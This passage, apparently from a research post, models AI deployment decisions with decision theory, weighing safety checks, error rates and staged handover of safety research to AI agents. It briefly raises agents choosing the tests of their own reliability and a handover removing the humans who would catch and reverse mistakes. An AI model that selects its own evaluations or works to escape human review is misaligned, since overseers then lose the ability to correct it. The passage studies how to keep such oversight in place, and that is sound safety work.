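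The adviser's best plan is now to provide enough evidence to make the check unnecessary for almost every system that passes. The decision-maker gets about 0.27 per decision, or 89% of the value of perfect information, and runs the check on about one system in 180. If she learns that the check misses exactly the same systems as the required test, she can ignore the check and still get 0.24. With this combination, she doesn't have to promise to turn down systems she wants to deploy, but she does need people who can measure both error rates and have time to run the check when the evidence is weak.

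The decision-maker could add an outside approver if she expects commercial pressure to change her mind. She could also let a well-meaning adviser add tests that can only block a deployment. Bars and caps are better as an extra limit than as the main protection, because they fail when she breaks her own rules.

The stakes are even higher in a handover, where a company lets agents run its safety research without people reviewing each result. Because the agents' own reliability is in question, neither they nor their copies should choose the tests of it. A handover can also remove the people who would notice a mistake and reverse it. If that raises the possible loss from 9 to 99, the decision-maker is unlikely to find enough unsafe systems to validate a sufficiently strict test.

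The decision-maker can make the decision easier to test by handing over work in stages and keeping enough people to take back the work from each stage. This helps only if a stage reduces the possible loss by more than it reduces the possible gain. For example, agents could run experiments and propose conclusions while people still controlled which conclusions counted towards a release. If that brought the possible loss back down to nine times the possible gain, a test that passes 1% of unsafe systems would again recover 79% of the value of perfect information.
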